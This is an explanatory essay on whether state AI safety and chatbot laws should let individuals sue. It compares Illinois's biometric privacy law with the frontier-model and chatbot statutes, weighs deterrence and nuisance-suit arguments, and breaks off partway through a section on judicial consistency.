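# Private rights of action in state AI safety laws

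## How private suits work and which AI safety laws allow them

A private right of action lets a private person, not only the government, sue over a breach of a statute. Some of the AI safety laws that American states passed in 2025 and 2026 include one, so a person harmed by a breach can sue the company for money. Other AI safety laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general. Supporters of private suits expect them to make companies comply, while opponents expect mostly nuisance litigation, in which companies pay to settle weak claims. Much of this disagreement is about facts, and many of the relevant facts come from experience with an older Illinois privacy law.

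That law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), requires a company to give notice and obtain written consent before it collects fingerprints, face scans and similar data, and it lets individuals sue. It produced the country's best-known wave of private suits over privacy. In 2026 Illinois also adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), a safety law for developers of the most capable AI models, but barred private suits under it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

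The bar on private suits may reflect Illinois's judgment of its own biometric law, but Illinois may also have copied it. New York had already put nearly the same clause into its frontier AI law, and Illinois followed New York and California closely in definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that Illinois lawmakers added the bar by amendment, along with a delay from 2027 to 2028. After the signing, the newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill, the House had passed it unanimously and only five senators had voted against it.

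### The parts of a private right of action

Anyone drafting a private right of action must decide who may sue, what that person must prove, what a winner can recover and who pays the lawyers. Section 20 of BIPA is a useful example because it covers all four in a few hundred words.

The current text, the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, lets "any person aggrieved by a violation" of the act sue in an Illinois circuit court or add the claim to a case that a federal court is already hearing. Who can sue depends on whether "aggrieved" covers only people who have lost something, such as money or a job, or anyone whose rights under the act a company ignored. The Illinois Supreme Court took the wider reading in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). Martin explains in *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Class Action to Proceed* that the plaintiff could proceed without alleging "some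 actual injury or adverse effect" beyond the violation of her rights.

The plaintiff therefore has fairly little to prove. In a typical consent case, she must show that a private company took her biometric data without the notice and written consent the act requires, and that it was at least negligent. Whether the company has a signed consent form often decides the matter.

Under the Illinois law, a plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual damages if those are greater. The law calls these sums liquidated damages, but they are more generally known as statutory damages. The law fixes the amount for each violation or person, and the plaintiff does not have to prove the size of her loss. Legislatures tend to use statutory damages when a loss may be real but is hard to measure in money. The harm from a leaked face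 scan, for example, is hard to value, partly because the person cannot change her face. The court may also grant an injunction, which is an order to stop or change a practice.

Since August 2, 2024, section 20 has also provided that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method commits only one violation of the consent requirement, for which the person can recover at most once. A worker who clocks in by fingerprint 500 times a year therefore has one such claim, not 500. A parallel rule for disclosure counts one violation per recipient, so the text still seems to allow one recovery for collecting a fingerprint and another for disclosing it.

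In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers. Section 20 instead provides for fee-shifting, which makes a losing defendant pay the winning plaintiff's legal fees, expert witness fees and other litigation costs. Without this rule, few lawyers would take a $1,000 claim on its own, because the first days of work would cost more than the claim could bring in.

### How small sums become large ones

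Fee-shifting makes it possible to bring a small claim, and class actions make bringing one attractive. In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all class members who do not opt out.

The defendant's potential liability is then the number of people multiplied by the sum per person, and none of them has to show a loss. Suppose a warehouse scans the fingerprints of 800 workers without written consent. One worker suing alone over a negligent violation can claim $1,000. The whole class can claim $800,000, or $4 million if the company was reckless. If a photo app scans the faces of two million people in Illinois, the class can claim $2 billion at the lower rate or $10 billion at the higher one.

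The cost of bringing the case does not grow in the same way. If the warehouse used one time clock and one set of forms, the evidence that proves the first worker's claim also proves the other 799. That shared evidence makes a workforce a convenient class, as does a payroll that lists every member. In most of the early BIPA suits, employees sued their employers, according to *Illinois Supreme Court Issues Ruling On What "Aggrieved" Means*, a law-firm commentary on the *Rosenbach* ruling.

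Claims add up this easily only when the same evidence proves all of them. If a statute requires each plaintiff to show her own injury, and one user lost sleep while another lost money, a court has to examine their claims separately, which weakens the case for a single class. A statute's definition of who may sue therefore affects the total at stake as much as the dollar figure does.

### What changes when only the state can sue

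Public enforcement means enforcement by a state attorney general or agency, usually through civil penalties, which a company pays to the state for breaking the law. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, is an example. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, skips its audit, fails to report a serious safety incident or departs from its own published safety framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, with a maximum of $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the attorney general can bring the case, and the money goes into a fund that the attorney general's office uses, not to people hurt by the violation.

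The SB 315 penalty rises with the number of violations, while a BIPA class recovery rises with the number of people. At BIPA's negligent rate of $1,000 per person, a class of 1,000 people could claim $1 million, the same as the maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 315. A smaller class would claim less than that penalty, and a class of one million would claim a thousand times more. The developers subject to SB 315's penalty have annual revenue above $500 million, so a first violation can cost them at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. That is far less than the recoveries that made BIPA famous, and whether it is enough to deter developers is open to argument.

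Public and private enforcement also differ in who decides whether to sue. An attorney general chooses which cases to bring, with a limited staff and many other statutes to enforce, and an injured person generally cannot compel a suit. A private plaintiff needs only a lawyer who thinks the case will pay. But a public enforcer can act where no individual has a claim worth bringing, and can do so without a statute about AI. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

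### Nuisance suits and no-injury suits

Critics of private rights of action often complain about two things at once, and the complaints have different remedies.

A nuisance suit is a weak claim that the defendant settles because fighting it would cost more. Suppose a plaintiff demands $400,000 and has a one in twenty chance of winning, so the claim is worth about $20,000. If the defense would cost the company $250,000, fighting costs it $270,000 on average, and it saves money by settling for anything less. The usual fee-shifting rule does not help the company, because it covers only the plaintiff's legal fees, and only if the plaintiff wins.

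In a no-injury suit, the plaintiff sues over a real breach of a statute but shows no harm beyond the breach. In *Rosenbach*, the amusement park company Six Flags objected that neither the plaintiff nor her son had suffered any injury from what it regarded as a technical violation. A company can raise this objection even if it has no defense on the breach itself.

A no-injury suit can be legally strong. A warehouse worker whose employer never asked for consent may have an almost unbeatable case without having been harmed. A nuisance suit can be weak even when it alleges very serious harm, as when a plaintiff blames an injury on a chatbot that he barely used. If the law requires proof of injury, the worker's case fails, but the chatbot case survives at least until someone tests the evidence. Early dismissal of weak claims has the opposite effect, ending the chatbot case and letting the worker's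 proceed.

Lobbying tends to blur the difference between no-injury suits and nuisance suits. RMAI, a trade association for the debt-collection industry, told its members that it had worried from the start that a 2025 New York consumer protection bill would create a "no injury/no harm" private right of action. The phrase describes a suit without harm, but people debating new bills often use it to mean a suit without merit. The difference also matters for judging evidence, because a large number of settlements in no-injury cases could mean either that companies were paying off bad claims or that they had broken the law and knew it. Unlike nuisance suits, no-injury suits have many defenders, who argue that a safety rule should apply before someone gets hurt.

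### Which AI laws let people sue

Most of the AI safety laws of 2025 and 2026 fall into two families. Frontier-model laws impose safety, disclosure and incident-reporting duties on developers of the most capable AI models, which California, New York and Illinois define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties concern catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Chatbot safety laws require companies that offer companion chatbots to take steps such as disclosing that the user is talking to an AI and responding to signs of suicide risk.

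All three states rely on public enforcement for their frontier-model laws. California's SB 53, the first of these laws, has no provision allowing or barring private suits, whereas New York's law expressly rules them out, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. California comes closest to an exception in its protections for employees. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report dangers and sets rules on the burden of proof for disputes that reach a court.

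Older summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) describe a text that will never take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and an amendment enacted in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to *The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same penalty limits as Illinois's law. It also lets a state office charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a registration statement, and Illinois has a similar rule.

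The New York and Illinois acts leave other legal rights and remedies in place. A person injured by a model can therefore still sue the developer on an ordinary claim, such as negligence, but cannot sue for breach of the act itself.

State chatbot safety laws differ on whether users can sue. New York's first law on AI companions, in force since November 5, 2025, requires providers to disclose that the user is not talking to a human and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) explains. Only the attorney general can enforce it. California, Oregon and Washington let users sue, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). California and Oregon wrote the right into their chatbot laws and set a sum of $1,000 per violation. Washington made a breach of its chatbot law a breach of the state's Consumer Protection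 Act, which private plaintiffs can already enforce. Unlike BIPA as the Illinois court reads it, the California and Oregon laws require an injury or loss. Despite this requirement, California's right to sue immediately drew attention for the size of the claims it might allow, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

Legislatures have added to the list since July 2026. On September 10, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill, although chatbot operators could face liability under it. California has also temporarily banned toys that contain companion chatbots, and Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists that law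 as having a private right of action. New York kept to public enforcement in its second chatbot law, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28. That law targets a dozen "unsafe" features for minors and gives the attorney general power to sue.

| Law and starting date | Main duty | Who may sue | Maximum sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Gluck |
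| New York RAISE, as amended (January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027, main duties 2028) | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Illinois General Assembly |
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; keep a suicide-prevention protocol | Injured persons | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Gluck |
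| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | Similar, plus limits on emotional manipulation of minors | Injured persons | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Gluck |
| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Similar, with hourly reminders for minors | Users and the attorney general, through the Consumer Protection Act | No fixed sum in the chatbot law | Gluck |
| California SB 1119 (July 2027) | Assess risks to children; submit to independent audits | The state; children who suffer actual harm, for parts of the law | Penalties of $5,000 per negligent and $15,000 per intentional violation | Orrick |
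| California SB 867 (January 2027 to January 2031) | Do not make or sell toys with companion chatbots | Injured persons | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Orrick |
| New York S9051B (January 2027) | Keep a dozen unsafe features away from minors | Attorney general | Monetary damages; also shutdown of the chatbot and destruction of data | Levy |

Of the nine laws in the table, only SB 53 and SB 243 had taken effect by early December 2026. The other seven have no enforcement record, which is one reason both sides argue so much about BIPA.

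Some state laws are harder to classify because the legislature tied them to a general consumer statute, and the right to sue depends on what that statute allows. Gluck and Fryc, who chart chatbot bills by enforcer, list Maine's 2025 chatbot disclosure law under the attorney general, but Cooley notes that the consumer statute behind it has a limited private right of action. Orrick reports that Hawaii, Colorado and Connecticut have also tied chatbot laws to their rules on unfair or deceptive trade practices. A simple count of states for and against private suits would therefore be misleading. Idaho and Iowa have another variant, which sets an amount of $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator.

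The split between the two families of laws roughly follows whether the harm has an identifiable victim. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, his family can hire a lawyer. A developer that files an incident report late may have injured nobody, or may have slightly raised the risk to millions of people, so it is hard to say who should sue. But a law's subject does not determine who enforces it, since New York and California chose different enforcers for chatbots that talk to children.

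Legislators can choose among three approaches. The first is to allow broad private suits, as BIPA does, so that anyone whose rights under the statute a company has violated can claim a fixed sum and lawyers' fees without showing further harm. The second is to allow only public enforcement, which all three states in the table chose for their frontier-model laws. The third is to allow private suits but limit them, for example by capping total damages, requiring actual harm, or including a cure period, a fixed time in which a company can fix a violation to avoid liability. SB 1119 takes this third approach, letting a child sue only after suffering actual harm and only over certain parts of the law.

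## The case for letting individuals sue

Legislatures fought over private suits in privacy law before they took up AI, and some bills failed as a result. In 2021 the Florida House voted 118 to 1 for a privacy bill that gave residents a right to sue. Under pressure from industry, the state Senate passed a similar bill without that right. The House refused to accept it, and neither version became law. Lauren Scholz, a law professor at Florida State University, recounts the episode in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022) as part of a general defense of private suits. Scholz wants private suits to supplement public enforcement, as they already do in American antitrust, securities, civil rights and employment law. This arrangement is known as hybrid enforcement.

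The case she and others make rests on five premises:

1. Public enforcers have the staff and money to pursue only a small share of violations.
2. Injured people and their lawyers have information that the state lacks.
3. Private plaintiffs can sue when an attorney general is unwilling, or under political pressure not to.
4. Damages go to the people a company has hurt, while penalties go to the state.
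5. Denying people the power to enforce their own rights denies their dignity.

The points about staff, information and politics are reasons to expect companies to break the law less often if individuals can sue them. Compensation and dignity would be reasons to allow suits even if compliance stayed the same.

### Staff, money and political will

Scholz's account of public enforcement mostly describes cases that enforcers do not get to. Under HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, officials concentrate on breaches that affect groups of patients. They usually take no action for a single patient, who cannot sue under the law herself. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal privacy enforcer, brings fairly few cases, hoping that other companies will take note, and says it needs more resources.

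Amy Keller, a plaintiffs' lawyer at the firm DiCello Levitt, makes the same complaint about the states. She lists seven, including Florida and Utah, that passed privacy or technology laws without a private right of action and left enforcement to regulators. None of the seven, she argues, gave those regulators extra resources to handle the thousands of data breaches each year. Keller's firm makes its money from private suits, so she has a financial interest in the issue, but a legislature can check her point about resources against its own budget.

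Scholz thinks that without an overhaul of American public administration, public enforcement alone is unlikely to do as well as a hybrid of public and private enforcement. A legislature worried about understaffing could hire more staff, which would increase enforcement and keep a public official in charge of choosing the cases. But it could also cut the enforcement budget in any year, whereas a right to sue lasts until someone repeals it. How much the limits of public enforcement matter probably depends on the law. A small office could plausibly monitor the few developers that SB 315 covers, but it could not follow what chatbots tell millions of users.

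Some of Scholz's evidence is weaker than it looks. She cites a newspaper report that the Federal Communications Commission had fined robocallers $208 million by March 2019 and collected $6,790. But robocallers are often hard to find and have little money, so a private plaintiff would also struggle to collect from them. The big AI companies, by contrast, are easy to find and can pay. She also describes how websites escape the federal children's privacy law by having each user claim to be over 13. That is a gap in the duty the law imposes, so a parent with a right to sue would face the same problem.

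Even with enough staff and money, an attorney general may not want to bring a case. Most states elect their attorney general, and the company may be a large employer or a donor. Scholz writes that private enforcement is available "even when agency funding or political will is lacking." Her argument relies partly on what she calls sticklers, the few customers who insist on their rights when most people would not. A company cannot tell in advance which customers are sticklers, so it has a reason to follow the rules with all of them.

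Opponents answer that declining to sue is often sensible. A statute about a fast-changing technology will forbid some harmless conduct, and an official can overlook that conduct, while a lawyer working for a share of the recovery has no reason to. Supporters say the legislature should then fix the statute, since a company cannot safely rely on an official's restraint. They are right in principle, but a fix can take a long time. Illinois passed BIPA in 2008 and did not limit repeat claims by the same person until 2024.

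Private plaintiffs in federal court must have standing, meaning that they have suffered an injury of the kind a court can hear, and many federal courts have turned away privacy plaintiffs who could not show one. Scholz concedes that public enforcers do not face this problem. She thinks they are also better placed to act on widespread harms that are small for each person, because courts have become less receptive to class actions over small claims.

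### What lawsuits bring to light

Once a lawsuit gets past its early stages, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Scholz considers this process, called discovery, one of the main reasons to let people sue. Many privacy violations happen where no official can see them, as when one company quietly sells customer data to another. She also points to systems, such as search engines and trading software, whose output everyone can see but only insiders can explain. She cites several empirical studies in which discovery exposed hidden misconduct and led companies to reform, sometimes in ways no court had ordered. She adds that even a failed suit can alert a regulator to a problem.

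The argument applies well to chatbots. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, the transcript is on his phone, and his parents may read it months before any regulator learns of the case.

An attorney general can also demand documents, usually before filing suit, but that power helps only after the office suspects something. A more serious objection is that information uncovered in a private suit may never become public. A plaintiff can accept money to stay silent, and Scholz acknowledges the worry that private litigants and their lawyers will put their own interests ahead of the public's interest in openness. Many online contracts also send disputes to private arbitration and forbid group claims, so some cases never reach a courtroom. When a complaint is filed in open court, however, it remains public after the parties settle.

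This case for private suits depends on someone outside the company noticing the harm. If a developer quietly departs from its published safety framework, its users have no transcript that would reveal it. An employee might know, but usually has no claim to bring.

### Compensation and dignity

Keller writes that laws without a private right of action "do little to help put money back into the pockets of consumers." Her examples of what private suits can do include settlements of $725 million with Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal and up to $505.5 million with the credit bureau Equifax over a 2017 data breach.

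These totals look smaller when divided among the victims. The Equifax breach exposed nearly 150 million people, so even the maximum comes to about $3.40 each. The plaintiffs in both cases also won their money with common-law claims and existing consumer statutes. Keller uses this to argue that the new state laws added nothing for victims, but an opponent could just as easily conclude that victims did not need a new right to sue. The compensation argument is more persuasive for serious individual injuries, such as those in the chatbot cases, because one family's loss may be large and a penalty paid to the state would not compensate them.

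Scholz argues that privacy is a personal right, so a person whose privacy a company has invaded should be able to contest the invasion herself. In Scholz's view, letting her sue acknowledges her dignity, regardless of the amount she could recover. If the decision to sue is left to an official, she can at most be a witness in a case someone else controls.

A critic might reply that a class action does much the same thing, since most class members never meet the lawyer and some learn of the case only from a settlement notice. Scholz does not answer this directly, though she admits that her two aims can conflict. She notes that a law allowing suits only against large companies may support public enforcers well but leave people wronged by small companies with no claim. She also suggests limited rights, such as a right to an explanation or to have data deleted, which would respect the individual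 without putting large sums at stake. The dignity argument therefore supports access to court more than it supports large damages. It also applies only when a company has violated an individual's right, and filing an incident report late under a frontier-model law may not violate anyone's.

A right to sue can achieve little in practice. Scholz reports that most commentators consider the ordinary privacy torts ineffective, while trade secret law protects companies' confidential information well, even though private parties enforce both. She attributes much of the difference to proof of harm, because judges readily see a stolen trade secret as a loss but struggle to see an invasion of privacy as one. This difficulty is a strong argument for statutory damages.

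### The arithmetic of deterrence

The prediction about compliance has a standard form in economics, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a violation causes harm H, and a company that commits it has a probability p of paying a sanction S. On average the violation costs the company p × S. To make that equal to the harm, the law must set

S = H / p.

A company that faces this sanction, and cares only about average cost, will comply whenever compliance is cheaper than the harm it prevents.

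Suppose a chatbot company leaves out a required safeguard and the violation causes $50,000 of harm. If the attorney general is the only enforcer and catches 2 percent of violations, the sanction has to be $2.5 million for the expected sanction to equal the harm. If private plaintiffs raise that rate to 20 percent, $250,000 is enough.

| | Attorney general alone | With private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
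| Chance that a violator pays | 2% | 20% |
| Sanction needed to match $50,000 of harm | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| Average cost of violating if the sanction is $250,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Average cost of violating if the sanction is $2.5 million | $50,000 | $500,000 |

These percentages are invented, and much of the dispute is about the real ones. But the formula shows why a fixed penalty that sounds large can still be too low. SB 315's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, so at a 2 percent detection rate a developer expects to pay $20,000. That is enough only for violations that cause less than $20,000 of harm on average.

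Becker saw that a government can raise a fine at almost no cost, while catching more violators takes investigators and courts. Under his formula, a 2 percent chance of paying $2.5 million deters as well as a 20 percent chance of paying $250,000. But Scholz, quoting the legal scholar Bruce Klaw, points to criminological research which found that the likelihood of detection and punishment matters more than severity. If that holds for companies, private suits would deter better than the formula implies, and with smaller sums. It may not, because criminology deals largely with people deciding whether to commit crimes, and a company with lawyers and insurers may be closer to Becker's calculating offender.

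The simple formula also leaves out suits against companies that obey the law. Suppose one in ten compliant companies is sued anyway and settles for $100,000. Compliant companies then pay an average of $10,000 in settlements, and the advantage of compliance falls from $50,000 to $40,000. If plaintiffs sued compliant and noncompliant companies at the same rate and settled on the same terms, private suits would cost the industry a great deal without deterring violations. The number of suits is therefore a poor measure of deterrence without some estimate of how much more likely violators are to pay than compliant companies.

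### The danger of too much enforcement

William Landes and Richard Posner gave the best-known warning about private enforcement in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975). In Gary Becker's model of law enforcement, the state chooses the size of the fine separately from how hard it looks for violators, so it can combine a very high fine with very little effort to find them. If private enforcers keep the fine, a higher fine gives more people a reason to look for violators. A fine that would be ideal under state enforcement will then lead private enforcers to over-enforce.

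In the chatbot example, the state sets the sanction at $2.5 million because it catches only 2 percent of violators. It then offers that sum to private plaintiffs, whose suits raise the share caught to 20 percent. A violation now costs the company $500,000 on average, ten times the harm, so the company would spend $400,000 on precautions, or withdraw the product, to avoid risking $50,000 of harm. Lowering the sanction to $250,000 would solve this only if plaintiffs kept suing at the same rate, but some would stop suing if the reward were a tenth as large.

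Supporters can answer that Landes and Posner's enforcers are free to pursue any violation they find, while a private right of action normally belongs only to the people affected, many of whom never notice the violation or do not bother to sue. This answer is somewhat weaker where class actions are easy to bring, because a lawyer then needs only one willing plaintiff to bring everyone's claim.

Scholz replies that over-deterrence is a generic worry and that legislators should look at the particular right they are creating. She argues that such rights need not be broad or carry extreme penalties, and that legislators can tailor them to get the amount of enforcement they want. She offers three federal statutes as successes. The telemarketing law allows up to $500 per violation, or triple damages if the violation is willful. The credit reporting law has a minimum of $100 in statutory damages,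 and the law on drivers' records sets $2,500. She says it is "no accident" that all three combine private suits with public enforcement.

The examples show that a law that awards modest fixed sums can work. They are weaker evidence that private suits made these laws work, since Scholz picked three successes and did not compare them with similar laws that lack a right to sue. BIPA provides much more evidence on both deterrence and over-enforcement.

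### Bills that would let people sue over AI

Some AI bills go beyond letting people sue over missing disclosures and make companies liable for the injuries their systems cause. New Jersey's A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026, would classify chatbots as consumer products and require their providers to ensure that using them does not injure anyone. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that a provider could be liable even after taking all reasonable care. Under this standard, called strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but would presumably still have to show that the chatbot caused the injury.

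The bill is broader than the companion-chatbot laws. It covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots, and it applies to businesses that make a chatbot available as well as to its developer. Each violation of its specific requirements, which include limits on the use of chat logs, could bring a civil penalty of $5,000. Affected users could sue for actual damages, lawyers' fees and court costs. An Assembly committee voted 5–1–1 on October 19 to advance the bill, and in mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would set penalties of $20,000 per violation but give companies a defense if they had made reasonable efforts to prevent the harm.

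A5607 follows a model bill by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, three advocacy groups. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open, and argues that its maker should be held responsible in the same way. The groups present the bill as an addition to existing law on negligence, product liability and deceptive practices, according to Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026). In February, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced a closely related bill in Illinois, HB 5044, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026). Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar have sponsored a federal version.

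These bills are more cautious than BIPA in that a user can recover only her actual damages, which rules out most no-injury suits. By the H/p calculation, this limit may also deter too little. If one injured user in five sues and wins, a company that pays each winner only what she lost will pay for a fifth of the harm it causes. Fee-shifting would make more claims worth bringing, and the $5,000 penalties would add somewhat to what companies pay, but they could still pay far less than the harm they cause when injuries are hard to trace to a chatbot.

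U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on October 7, 2026, called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue the developer when they are harmed by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). For example, an agent working for someone else might damage the computers of a business that has no contract with the developer and may never have used its product.

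The idea has some Republican support. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined the Democrat Dick Durbin in introducing the AI LEAD Act, which would also treat AI systems as products and let people sue over the harm they cause. In his announcement of the bill, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child.

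The Trump administration also favors liability, but thinks existing law provides it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that current liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage or how careful its developer had to be.

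## The case for leaving enforcement to the state

The main opponents of private suits over AI want the state to punish companies for breaking safety rules, and individuals to sue only over harm they have suffered. Goldberg and Hansen make this case in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (2025), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats. Both are lawyers at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies. They borrow an illustration from *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision on standing, in which a reckless driver swerves across the lanes near a woman driving home but misses her. The Court thought she could sue only if he had hit her. The police could still fine him, and Goldberg and Hansen want an attorney general to play roughly that role. When the institute released the paper, Goldberg warned against letting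 private lawyers turn AI enforcement into "a for-profit game of bounty hunting."

Business groups make most of the same arguments. The Institute for Legal Reform is part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) are trade associations whose members have included Google, Meta and Amazon. Keller's firm earns money from suits, and these groups' funders and members would save money if there were fewer of them.

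### How lawyers choose whom to sue

In *Mapping a Privacy Path*, a report for the Institute for Legal Reform, Brown and Scott (2019) argue that government lawyers aim, at least in part, to stop bad actors, while plaintiffs' lawyers seek the largest payout and so go after "legitimate companies with deep pockets." Their main example is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the telemarketing law that Scholz counts as a success. They cite a study which found that plaintiffs suing under the act mostly targeted legitimate American businesses, while scam telemarketers escaped.

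A business can break this law without being careless. *Ill-Suited* (Brennan 2019), another Institute report, describes a patient who agrees to receive appointment reminders by text and later changes her phone number. The phone company reassigns her old number, the doctor's office texts the new owner, and that person can sue. A public enforcer would presumably take no action against the doctor.

The study's finding is less damning than it seems, because a judgment has little effect on a scammer who has no assets or can't be found. The AI companies with the most money also tend to have the most users, so a lawyer looking for a defendant who can pay will often choose a company that could do a lot of harm.

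But a lawyer choosing among rich companies will still prefer the violation that is easiest to prove for a large class. Suppose a chatbot company fails to tell a million users that they are talking to an AI, and its chatbot also gives dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager, who then dies. If the law awards $1,000 per person, the disclosure claim is worth up to $1 billion, and a few screenshots may prove it. The family's claim is worth far less and needs expert witnesses on what caused the death. This is a serious objection to laws that award a fixed sum without proof of harm, but a much weaker one to the California and Oregon chatbot laws, which require an injury.

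### Two kinds of pressure to settle

Brown and Scott write that companies may settle "regardless of whether they have done anything wrong," to avoid litigation costs, the risk of large damages and bad press.

David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell's *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (1985) explains how litigation costs let a plaintiff profit from a nuisance suit without intending to go to trial. Filing a complaint might cost only $5,000, but the company has to respond, or the court will normally rule for the plaintiff by default. If a full defense would cost $300,000 and the two sides settle for half of that, the plaintiff gets $150,000 for a claim with almost no merit.

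A company that expects many such suits can try to deter them by becoming known for fighting. Twenty settlements a year at $150,000 each would cost it $3 million. If it fights four suits at a total cost of $1.2 million, and this persuades other lawyers to stay away, it spends less. A large AI developer could afford that strategy, but a startup facing its first suit probably could not. CCIA (2026) warned that under a New York chatbot bill, S 9051, small companies "could be sued out of existence as they are starting up." It also complained that the bill's private right of action would allow costly claims based on "subjective criteria." The version that Governor Hochul signed in October leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

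The second pressure to settle comes from the size of the possible judgment. If a million people can each claim $1,000, a suit on behalf of all of them with a 5 percent chance of winning is worth $50 million on average. If the defense would cost another $5 million, the company should be willing to pay up to $55 million to settle. It may pay more if losing would bankrupt it. This pressure is not limited to frivolous claims, and can also arise when a claim depends on a legal question that no court has answered.

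Goldberg and Hansen collect several Supreme Court warnings about this effect. In *Coopers & Lybrand v. Livesay* (1978), the Court wrote that a defendant facing a class action may find it prudent to settle and give up a good defense. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg later added that the danger is greater when a class action threatens "massive liability unmoored to actual injury."

Ginsburg's qualification matters because a company that pays $50 million to escape a 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion has paid only what the claim is worth on average. The complaint is strongest when $1 billion far exceeds the harm. If the missing disclosure cost each user $10, the total harm was $10 million, and the company pays five times that to settle a claim it would probably have won. Supporters of private suits can cite the H/p formula, under which $1 billion is the right sanction for $10 million of harm if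 only one violator in a hundred pays. That rate might hold for secret data sales, but anyone who opens a chatbot can see that a disclosure is missing.

The two kinds of pressure call for different remedies. The table shows the most each company would pay to settle, assuming it cares only about average cost and the billion-dollar claim is strong enough to avoid early dismissal.

| Rule | Claim with almost no merit, $300,000 to defend | 5% chance of a $1 billion judgment, $5 million to defend |
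|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $300,000 | $55 million |
| Judge dismisses very weak claims after $30,000 of defense work | $30,000 | $55 million |
| Losing plaintiff pays the company's defense costs | Close to zero | About $50 million |
| Total damages capped at $20 million | $300,000 | $6 million |

Early dismissal helps only the first company, and a damages cap only the second. With the cap, $5 million of the $6 million is defense costs, so a huge class action with capped damages can become close to a nuisance suit. Making losing plaintiffs pay the defense costs would nearly eliminate the first company's problem, but would also deter people with good claims and little money.

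### Judges, agencies and technical questions

Opponents also doubt that courts can produce clear rules for AI. Brennan argues that private suits let plaintiffs' lawyers "set policy nationwide" through rulings that vary from one district to the next. NetChoice (2026) made a similar argument against Illinois SB 316, a companion-chatbot bill separate from the frontier-model law SB 315. It predicted that private litigation over complex, fast-changing systems would produce inconsistent interpretations and that some companies would withdraw AI services from the state.

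Brennan's example of inconsistency comes from a federal law on what merchants may print on credit card receipts. A federal appeals court held that a restaurant had not injured a customer by printing his card's expiration date, while a trial court in Florida held that a customer suffers harm as soon as the merchant prints an unlawful receipt. But these courts disagreed only about standing to sue, so a merchant could still have read the rule on receipts and followed it.

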